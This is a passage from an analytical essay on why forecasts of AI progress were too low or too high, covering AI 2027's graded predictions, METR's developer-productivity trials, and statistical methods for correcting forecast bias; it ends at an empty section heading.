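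AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some of the project's staff ranked well overall in the survey. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast. They did worst, relative to other respondents, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

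### AI 2027 and its grades

People from the same group wrote the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors have since compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events. They express the result as a pace, where 100% means that progress matches the scenario and 50% means that it is half as fast.

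In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, which happened in October. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

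The 65% is the mean of the averages for each category of prediction, such as benchmarks and compute. Counting each prediction equally would have given a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule.

The result for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. Time horizons at an 80% success rate grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the forecast model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

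The AI Futures Project's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind its scenario because it had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting point. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. The project explained to a reader that METR's study of programmers had not yet come out when it wrote the scenario. It had misjudged how large the speedup already was, but its forecast of the rate of change may have been fine.

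In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade, estimating that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and using 75% for its calculations. The AI Futures Project had also dropped old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and their large miss on SWE-bench Verified. This probably explains some of the rise from 65%, though progress may have sped up too. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The scenario's largest error in the August grading was on public concern about AI, which grew much less than both the scenario and the survey's respondents had predicted.

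The scenario was never a median forecast, so none of these grades is a signed error in the usual sense. The authors called 2027 their most likely single year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly "80th percentile fast". If so, a well-calibrated author would expect an 80% chance of progress being slower than the scenario. A pace of 65% or 75% of the scenario's therefore doesn't show that the authors were biased toward fast progress.

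The authors nevertheless use the pace to adjust their own forecasts. In August they calculated that AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Less than three months later, they had new evidence of faster progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a speedup from AI of 1.7 times, which would put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

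This is only one rough estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that METR found most informative was open to several interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is about right, though, AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which was behind the scenario in the August grading, was ahead of it by November. In that case, slowing the authors' forecasts by their past average error would have made that forecast worse.

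### Programmers with and without AI

The most careful study of a real-world effect is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

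The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. The researchers also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economics experts for forecasts, gave them details of the study, and offered at least $50 for an accurate answer. The machine-learning experts predicted a 38% reduction and the economics experts 39%. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The table gives these results in minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI, along with those of a second experiment that METR began in August 2025.

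| | Minutes with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 46 | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 37 | |
| Economics experts' forecast | 37 | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 71 | 61 to 83 |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | 49 | 37 to 65 |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 58 | 51 to 65 |

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged AI's effect on their total time, although they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their estimates for each task correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

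In these forecasts, the developers and experts judged the usefulness of existing tools in a setting that was difficult for AI, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores predict how fast AI will improve. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, the developers knew them very well, and much of what a good solution required wasn't written down. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon help in the same setting.

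Later evidence suggests that they were right about better models. In the second experiment, the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable and think they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

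The developers' original forecast of 46 minutes was badly wrong in early 2025, but it is well inside the later interval for the returning group, so it may have been about right for the same people within a year. A forecaster who corrected for the first trial's error by adding about 25 minutes to any new forecast of this kind would have predicted that AI still made these developers slower.

Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial, but it gives much higher estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both were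 overstating their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Forecasts of uplift that are resolved by self-report could therefore look accurate, or even too low, when they were too high.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours for the same task, making a training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. This measures the improvement from one model to the next, which is closer to what capability forecasters usually try to predict. It doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

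### Possible explanations

People may expect too little from AI on benchmarks and too much in ordinary work partly because benchmarks have clean scoring, which gives developers a definite number to improve and quick feedback on each attempt. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that, in several of the projects from their trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help but usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of these solutions would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code works, but the project's maintainers would send them back.

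This explains why AI does better on tests than in real work, but a forecaster who understood it could predict both correctly. It produces the observed errors only if people base every forecast on one general impression of AI's capability, which would make their forecasts too low for tests and too high for work. That seems plausible for the experts who expected AI to save programmers almost 40% of their time. It fits the 2025 survey less well, because respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, which also has clean scoring.

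AI companies' incentives also matter, perhaps mostly through what forecasters believed about them. Several survey respondents predicted a high score on SWE-bench Verified because companies work hard to do well on it and feature it in their announcements. On Cybench, many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. Forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so reasoning about incentives pushed people in the wrong direction both times. It is hard to know how much this reasoning mattered, because the explanations come from only a few dozen respondents and some also failed to continue the existing trend on Cybench.

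Delays in adoption could explain why real-world effects fall short even when AI performs well. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but total software output rose less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, involved more comments and led to more requests for changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. A forecaster who extrapolates from coding speed will overestimate real-world effects until firms reorganize the rest of the work.

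The contrast might also come from comparing different people. Hypermind's professional forecasters in 2021, the readers of an AI newsletter in 2025 and the economists in METR's trial had little in common, so their errors may differ for reasons unrelated to the kind of question. This matters less within a single study. The forecasts of benchmarks and of computing power both came from Metaculus, and largely the same survey respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The respondents' general expectations about AI don't seem to have mattered much either, since those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

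Revenue is still hard to reconcile with the simple rule. It measures real use, and it grew faster than even an unusually bullish group expected. Spending on three companies' AI grew almost fivefold in a year, so adoption can't have been slow in every sense. Stock-market measures followed a different pattern, as the Metaculus forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high and OpenAI's valuation lagged behind AI 2027's projection. "Economic impact" is therefore probably too broad a category for all its forecasts to share a single bias.

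Part of the answer may be that customers pay for the benefit they believe they get. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down, and many kept using Cursor afterward. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, which is worth paying for even if the work isn't faster. But AI also seems to have become more useful during 2025, when most of this revenue growth happened, and revenue figures alone don't show how much perceived and real benefit each contributed. If perceived benefit drove most of the growth, the underestimate of revenue is no reason to raise forecasts of uplift, but if real benefit did, forecasts of uplift made before 2025 may also be too low.

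## Why the forecasts were too low, and repairing the reasoning

Forecasters who know why they were wrong can fix the mistake instead of raising every new forecast by the same amount. At least seven causes could have made forecasts of AI progress too low.

### Missing a new method

A forecast will be too low if it assumes existing methods and somebody finds a much better one. Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3% on MATH, combined several improvements. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained it on web pages with the formulas intact, which earlier web collections had often stripped out. They prompted it with worked examples so that it would reason in steps (chain-of-thought prompting). They also took a majority vote among many answers, which helps because wrong answers vary more than right ones.

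Model size mattered much less than these changes. Going from the smallest version of PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, to the largest raised the MATH score by only 7 points. For the largest version, the mathematical training added 25 points and voting another 17. Even the smallest Minerva scored 14.1% without voting, more than the largest PaLM, so a forecaster who had predicted model growth perfectly would still have missed most of the gain.

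The Hypermind forecasters couldn't have read about chain-of-thought prompting or majority voting in the summer of 2021, because the papers on both came out in 2022. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could have read about both, and voting had already raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a test of easier word problems. Yet many of them seem not to have heard of Minerva when they made their first-round forecasts, which had a 95th percentile of 55% for 2024. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) thought they might also have run out of time in that round.

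Forecasters can learn about existing methods from a briefing on recent results. To account for methods nobody has invented yet, they can estimate how often important advances arrive. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If papers arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of a year without one is *e*^(−*λ*), which is 18% at that rate. He guessed that major papers on mathematics arrive at 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none in a year.

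If the two outcomes are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a 6% chance that neither kind of paper appears. Steinhardt raised this to a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH, because a slow year for one kind would probably be slow for the other and some researchers might not test their models on MATH. That left an 88% chance of significant progress by any method.

### Starting from an old score

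People often start from the latest published score and adjust it upward too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The published score may also be out of date, in which case even someone who expects the right amount of growth will forecast too low.

Hypermind displayed current scores next to its questions, and one participant suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. The contest's second year provides some support for this. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast of the best MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, below the 74% or so that a combination of Minerva and an older model could already have reached if someone had trained it.

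The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 happened to show how much a new score can change people's forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3's score, and around 10% too high once respondents could start from that score. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high even though some respondents started from 55% when o3 had already reached 72%.

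Scores can also go out of date during a survey. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a software task AI systems would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The survey listed a time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts had expected the horizon to grow by a factor of 2.3, which would raise the new figure to 7 hours. That is too high if Mythos's result already includes some of the growth they expected for the year. Forecasters who update the starting figure therefore still have to judge how much growth is left.

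Besides checking the date of the score, survey organizers could show how many problems at least one model has solved. This would have helped with LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the current set had only 15 problems. The top four models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, or 20%, before GPT-5.2 solved five.

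Minerva's results contained a similar clue. Its middle-sized version solved only 27.6% of the MATH problems with a single attempt, but in up to 256 attempts it found a correct answer with correct reasoning on at least 68%. The best score a year later was 69.6%. This kind of count can also give too high a forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested, but the best single score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

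### Lists of improvements

Forecasters who add up the improvements they can think of tend to forecast too low, because they leave out the ones they haven't thought of. Steinhardt made the best-documented forecast of this kind in July 2022, when he and his research group spent an hour considering how AI systems might improve on Minerva's MATH score. A year later, he estimated where the improvement had come from. The figures below are in percentage points and leave out some small items.

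| Source of improvement | Expected gain | Estimated actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among answers better than by majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

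Steinhardt found a total gain of 14 points "easy to imagine", because he expected only some of the items to happen. That was his 25th percentile for the gain if a large organization tried to improve the score, and his median was 21. The score rose by 19 points, of which his breakdown covers 18, so the actual gain was slightly below his median.

The list came close partly because its errors canceled out. Steinhardt expected the most from better ways of choosing among answers, and researchers found one worth about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded it. The record-setting model also had less specialized mathematical training than Minerva. General training data, which he had forgotten, offset these losses, as did a form of chain-of-thought reasoning he hadn't quite foreseen. He had been thinking mainly of better prompts, but OpenAI's researchers had trained the model on those of its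 own step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer.

An obvious repair is to add a line for "other" improvements, but its size is hard to estimate from this record. If only the general training data counts as unlisted, the list left out 2 of the 18 points, and the listed gains need to be raised by an eighth. If the training on step-by-step solutions also counts as unlisted, the list left out 10 points, and the listed gains need to be more than doubled.

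### Tests that look hard

People may assume that AI will take a long time to do well on a test that is hard for humans. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do. Several respondents to the AI Digest survey justified low forecasts by citing Cybench's difficulty, without explaining how they got from "hard" to a number. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, people with low forecasts often argued that language models were bad at interpreting images, but a model can do many of the tasks with text commands, without looking at the screen.

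The alternative is to look at how quickly scores rose on earlier tests. Steinhardt calculated that the best MATH score had risen by an average of 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that pace, it would reach 85% by June 2023. On older benchmarks, slower gains usually followed an early jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave a forecast of 71%. That guess matters quite a lot, since using 40% of the earlier pace would have given 64%, and using 80% would have given 78%.

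This repair can also make forecasts too high. Some respondents predicted high scores on SWE-bench Verified because benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start to rise, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. Judging by difficulty can lead to the same error. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so Epoch AI's analyst had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, but the actual score was 40.7%.

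### Spending

Developers can improve AI systems by spending more on training, so a forecaster who expects spending to level off will expect slower progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the cost of computing power for the largest AI experiment at $35 million, while the median expert put it at $60 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, notes that the superforecasters' figure was probably already too low when they submitted it, since Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost between $43 million and $50 million to train in 2022.

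The two groups also expected slow growth after that. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2030 imply that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' forecasts imply 6% to 20%. If the historical trend continued, spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Over six years, growth of 11% a year nearly doubles spending, while growth of 34% multiplies it by almost six.

Some participants argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Others thought the trend was unsustainable, that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models, or that companies had been spending for status. Any of these arguments may prove right, since the questions about 2030 haven't resolved. But the participants who gave low forecasts mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor, which is anchoring again. To correct for this, the organizers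 could show them the historical growth rate and ask when and why they expect it to fall.

It's unclear how much low spending forecasts contributed to the low benchmark forecasts. Steinhardt estimated that a larger model provided only 5 of the 18 points gained on MATH between 2022 and 2023, but he thought most of the gain on MMLU came from larger models with more training. Low spending forecasts can have a much larger effect on long-range predictions. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress into an Epoch AI model of when AI will transform the economy, the median date moved from 2036 to 2065.

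### Expecting developers to hide their scores

The best published score on a benchmark depends on both what AI systems can do and what developers choose to report. Many survey respondents may have given lower forecasts because they expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores.

Other questions in the same survey suggest that this wasn't the main problem. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models, which it would have had similar reasons to avoid doing. They gave a 60% chance of a higher level for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels went up. If respondents had mainly been worried about concealment, they should have been just as doubtful that the cybersecurity level would rise.

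Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be difficult, but a model could still reach the threshold by helping people with basic training.

To prevent both mistakes, organizers could ask separately about each way of meeting a threshold, and about how likely a developer is to publish a result if it has one. Someone who gives an 80% chance to the capability and 90% to publication should give the combined event 72%. A much lower answer would mean that the forecaster had some other doubt.

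### Faults in the forecasting platform

Hypermind's limit on the width of distributions made some misses look more extreme, but it hardly explains the low medians, since forecasters could center a narrow distribution on any score. One participant said he would have given more weight to high MATH scores if the form had let him combine several distributions. That would have lengthened the upper tail, but a small chance of a very high score has little effect on the median.

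Other features of the contest could have lowered the medians. Participants competed for a fixed pool of prize money, so anyone who told the others about a promising new method risked winning less. There was also very little discussion on the question pages. Another reader of Steinhardt's results asked whether the crowd forecast still included old predictions that nobody had updated. If it did, those predictions would have kept the median low after new information came out. Organizers can fix these problems by rewarding useful comments, as the 2022 tournament did, and by removing forecasts after a few months.

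### Which causes will persist

Better procedures can remove the platform faults entirely, and can prevent the misreading of thresholds and most of the problems with outdated scores. These repairs take little effort and can be made without knowing whether the errors made forecasts too high or too low. Forecasters should not apply the full correction from surveys with these faults to surveys without them.

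Some errors shrink even if forecasters don't change their procedure. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts within months as news of Minerva spread. People who expected companies to hide high scores on hacking tests have now seen companies publish several. Underestimates of current spending also tend to disappear as cost estimates come out, although people may keep expecting spending to stop growing.

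Forecasters will probably keep missing methods that don't exist yet and improvements they haven't thought of, and following the news more closely won't fix either problem. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey, forecast AI's software engineering abilities for that year. She revisited the forecasts ten months early, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because they already seemed much too conservative. Cotra works at METR, which runs some of the main tests of these abilities, so unfamiliarity with recent results probably doesn't explain the underestimate.

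Even if the causes of past errors persist, the size of the errors may vary. New methods may raise scores on a test by 40 points one year and not at all the next, and once forecasters start allowing for unknown methods, they may overestimate their effect.

### Repair compared with a bias correction

Repairing the reasoning behind a forecast can help with new kinds of question. The 38-point error on MATH has no obvious equivalent for a forecast of time horizons in hours or revenue in dollars, but checking that the starting figure is current helps with all three. It is also easier to know when a repair is complete. A survey needs no further updating once it lists the latest score, but the average error from past years can't be used to tell when forecasters have stopped making the mistake.

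Repairing the reasoning depends on the right diagnosis, and it is easy to invent an explanation after a miss. Steinhardt's breakdown of the MATH gain was a guess, partly because OpenAI hadn't published how it trained GPT-4 or on what data. Even a list of causes that adds up to the observed gain may include the wrong ones. A bias correction can work even if nobody knows why the forecasts were low, as long as the cause is still there.

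The SWE-bench Verified forecasts show that a plausible explanation can be weak evidence of why a forecast succeeded or failed. Respondents gave several reasons for expecting high scores, including that coding suits models trained to reason. Epoch AI's analyst found all these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the score was lower than forecast. If it had reached 90%, the same arguments would have seemed to explain why the forecasts were right. A diagnosis is more convincing if forecasters write down their reasoning beforehand, as Steinhardt did, so that they can later check each part of it.

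### Counting one cause twice

Using a repair and a bias correction together can count the same cause twice. Suppose someone in July 2022 wanted to forecast the best MATH score for June 2023. A year earlier, the Hypermind forecasters had predicted 21% for that date, and their forecast for June 2022 had just turned out to be 1.94 too low in log-odds.

| Method | Forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Original forecast from 2021 | 21% |
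| Original forecast with a bias correction | 65% |
| Steinhardt's list of improvements | 71% |
| Steinhardt's list with the same bias correction | 94% |
| Outcome | 69.6% |

The log-odds of 21% are −1.32, and adding 1.94 gives 0.61, or 65%. This is close to the actual result because the original forecasts for both years left out methods like Minerva's, so it is weak evidence of how well corrections work on new forecasts. Steinhardt's list starts from Minerva's score of 50.3% and adds further improvements, so it already includes what the Hypermind forecasters missed. The log-odds of the forecast from his list are 0.90, and adding 1.94 gives 2.84, or 94%, which is 25 points too high.

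People were tempted to do something like this at the time. Among his reasons for the new forecast, Steinhardt wrote that he had "underestimated progress in the past so should potentially adjust upwards". Any adjustment was small, since his first overall median was still 71%. He then raised it to 73% after seeing the Metaculus median of 74%. Some Metaculus forecasters had probably also raised their forecasts because of the MATH surprise, so copying them may have brought in the same adjustment indirectly. In the 2022 tournament, one participant quoted the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% outcome as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". That participant had learned of Minerva's score and the forecasters' error together, and could easily have adjusted for both.

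To avoid double counting, forecasters can correct only for the bias that remains after the repair. If the old forecasts were 12 points too low on average and the repair would have raised them by 8, the remaining correction is 4 points. The 8 is hard to estimate because people who redo old forecasts already know the outcome, and will think of the right improvements more easily than they would have at the time. A survey organizer could measure the effect without hindsight by giving a random half of the participants in the next survey the repaired version, with current scores and a line for unlisted improvements, and comparing the two halves' median forecasts.

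## Subtracting the average past error from a new forecast

Forecasters who can't find the cause of a bias can try to cancel it by subtracting their average past error from the next forecast. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows that, to minimize squared error, the best amount to subtract is the expected next error given everything known at the time. The average past error is only an estimate of that, and for AI it is based on very few cases.

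### The procedure

1. Choose past forecasts that resemble the new one in the kind of task, the time horizon and the people forecasting. Do this before looking at their errors.
2. Choose a scale, such as percentage points, log-odds or months.
3. On that scale, subtract each median forecast from its outcome and average the results.
4. Add the average to the new median and convert back to the original unit.
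5. Apply the same correction to forecasts that played no part in estimating it, and compare the misses with and without it.

Subtracting the average error in log-odds keeps the corrected score between 0% and 100%, but converting the result back to a percentage is reliable only for medians, not averages. Suppose a score's log-odds are equally likely to be 1 or 3. Their average is 2, which converts to 88%, but the two possible scores are 73% and 95%, which average 84%. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) addresses the same problem in sales forecasts by adding a second correction after the conversion. This second correction also has to be estimated from past data.

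### An illustration

This example illustrates the method and is not a serious estimate of the bias. The first-year Hypermind errors on MATH and MMLU were +1.94 and +0.47 in log-odds, for an average of +1.20. The example adds this average to the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey for 2025. For Cybench, the forecast of 62% has log-odds of 0.49, and adding 1.20 gives 1.69, or 84%.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Corrected | Outcome | Miss before | Miss after |
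|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 82% | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 28.3 |
| Average | | | | 10.1 | 14.2 |

The correction nearly eliminates the miss on Cybench and slightly reduces the one on OSWorld, but it spoils an almost perfect forecast of FrontierMath and doubles the miss on SWE-bench Verified. The average miss rises by about 40%.

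RE-Bench isn't in the table because its scores aren't percentages, but Epoch AI estimated that the highest possible score is about 1.82, so one can treat the scores as shares of that maximum. The correction would then raise the median forecast from 1.1 to about 1.5, while the actual score was 1.13.

This is a weak check of the method. The correction comes from two errors professional forecasters made in 2021, while the new forecasts came mostly from readers of an AI newsletter more than three years later and covered different tests. Some of the respondents had probably also heard about the earlier errors.

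The correction also depends on which results happened to be published in the last days of June 2022, so it could have helped, hurt a little or hurt a lot. If the MATH question had resolved one day earlier, when the best published score was 6.9%, its error would have been −0.67 and the average of the two errors about −0.10. The method would then have lowered all four forecasts slightly, for an average miss of 11.7 points, which is slightly worse than no correction. If instead someone had published the 19.1% that OpenAI's davinci-002 could score, and Google had released Minerva a day later, the correction would have been +0.48 and the average miss 8.5 points, which is better than no correction.

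### When a correction helps

Let *b* be the true bias of the new forecasts, and let *c* be the value that the correction would take on average if one could repeat the estimation many times with different past questions. Any single estimate will differ from *c* by chance, and *v* is the variance of those differences. Without a correction, bias adds *b*² to the expected squared error. With one, it adds

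(*b* − *c*)² + *v*

as long as the chance error in the correction is unrelated to the new forecast's own error. The scatter of the new forecasts is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. For a positive *c*, the correction reduces the expected squared error only if

*b* > *c*/2 + *v*/(2*c*)

If the past bias were known exactly, *v* would be zero, and subtracting that bias would help only if the new bias were more than half as large. The bias could therefore shrink by 40% and subtracting the full past bias would still help. Uncertainty about the past bias makes *v* positive, so the new bias has to be larger for the correction to help.

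In the illustration, the errors of +1.94 and +0.47 have a sample variance of 1.08, so their average has a variance of about 0.54. Using these as rough values, with *c* equal to 1.20, the new bias would have to be above 0.83 for the subtraction to help. The four errors from 2025 average +0.27 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.34. Even if the true bias in 2025 were twice that average, it would still be below 0.83.

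### Applying only part of the correction

Forecasters can reduce the risk by multiplying the correction by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. The contribution to the expected squared error becomes (*b* − *wc*)² + *w*²*v*, which is smallest when

*w* = *bc*/(*c*² + *v*)

If the bias has not changed, *b* equals *c* and the best weight is *c*²/(*c*² + *v*). With the numbers above, that weight is 0.73, so even a forecaster who is certain the bias is unchanged should add 0.88 instead of 1.20. A forecaster who expects half of the bias to remain should use a weight of 0.36 and add 0.44. With 20 independent past errors that had the same average and spread, the weight for an unchanged bias would be 0.96, so shrinkage would make little difference.

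These weights are probably still too high. Nobody knows *c*, and using the observed average instead tends to overstate *c*², because the square of a noisy estimate is larger on average than the square of the true value.

A simpler option is to use a fixed weight. For forecasts one period ahead, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* recommends adding half of the latest error as a reliable starting point in many applications, and estimating the weight only when there is enough data. In the illustration, half of the correction is +0.60. Adding it to the 2025 forecasts reduces the average miss from 10.1 points to 8.5, but the gain comes mostly from Cybench. On the other three benchmarks, the average miss rises from 6.8 points to 9.0.

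### Errors that share a cause

The calculation of *v* above treated the errors on MATH and MMLU as independent, but they probably weren't, since most benchmarks test the same few models.

*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for the correlation between errors that have a common component. If the common part has variance *σ*ᵧ² and the part specific to each forecast has variance *σ*₀², the correlation is

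*ρ* = *σ*ᵧ²/(*σ*₀² + *σ*ᵧ²)

In that paper, several experts forecast the same quantity, and the common part is that quantity's unpredictable movement. For forecasts of many benchmarks, the common part would be a surprise that affects them all, such as a better way of training models to reason. If the common and specific parts are equally large, *ρ* is 0.5, and ten questions provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

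A forecaster who looks only at the errors will usually not notice the problem. A shared surprise moves all the errors in the same direction, so they lie close together and their average looks precise. If *s*² is the sample variance of *n* errors, the usual estimate of *v* is *s*²/*n*. With correlated errors, this is too small by a factor of

(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)

For ten errors with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 11. For two errors it is 3, which raises *v* in the illustration from 0.54 to 1.62. Since this exceeds *c*² (1.45), applying the full correction would make the forecast worse on average even if the bias had not changed. The best weight for an unchanged bias falls from 0.73 to 0.47, close to the simple rule of one half.

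A cautious forecaster could average the errors within each year and treat each year as one observation. The 2022 errors on MATH and MMLU would then count as a single error of +1.20, and one error is not enough to estimate *v*. This may be too strict, because some surprises affect only one test, but treating every benchmark as new evidence is clearly too generous. For example, Metaculus's tournament had 32 resolved benchmark questions, but they covered only 13 measures on three dates.

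### Which past forecasts to use

The correction can be upward or downward depending on which past forecasts are used. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, the July 2021 review, found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Someone who relied on it when the Hypermind contest opened a month later would have lowered the MATH forecast. Two years later, the pooled results of Metaculus's AI tournament suggested no correction, while the benchmark questions alone suggested an upward one.

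The correction depends on which benchmarks from the Hypermind contest are included. The +1.20 leaves out the two computer-vision benchmarks, where one outcome was somewhat above the forecast and the other somewhat below. If those two errors roughly canceled, including them would halve the correction to about +0.60. Leaving them out seems reasonable for forecasts of language models, but someone who has already seen the results can find a reason for almost any selection.

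A narrow class of past forecasts, such as professional forecasters' one-year predictions of mathematics scores, should have a bias closer to that of the new forecast, which makes (*b* − *c*)² smaller in the formula for the benefit. But it contains few cases, so *v* is larger. A broad class should have a smaller *v* but a larger (*b* − *c*)². No class width is best in general, although with fewer than ten or so independent cases in total, splitting them into narrower classes will usually leave too few to estimate anything.

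Unusual events raise a similar difficulty. The largest misses on computing power in the Metaculus tournament came from a jump in the price of graphics chips. Open Philanthropy's analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), attributes the jump to pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both of which passed. Dropping those questions from the average would make sense if chip shortages were very rare. But a forecaster could also drop the MATH result because papers like Minerva's are rare, and then there would be hardly any bias left to correct.

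### Multipliers on time

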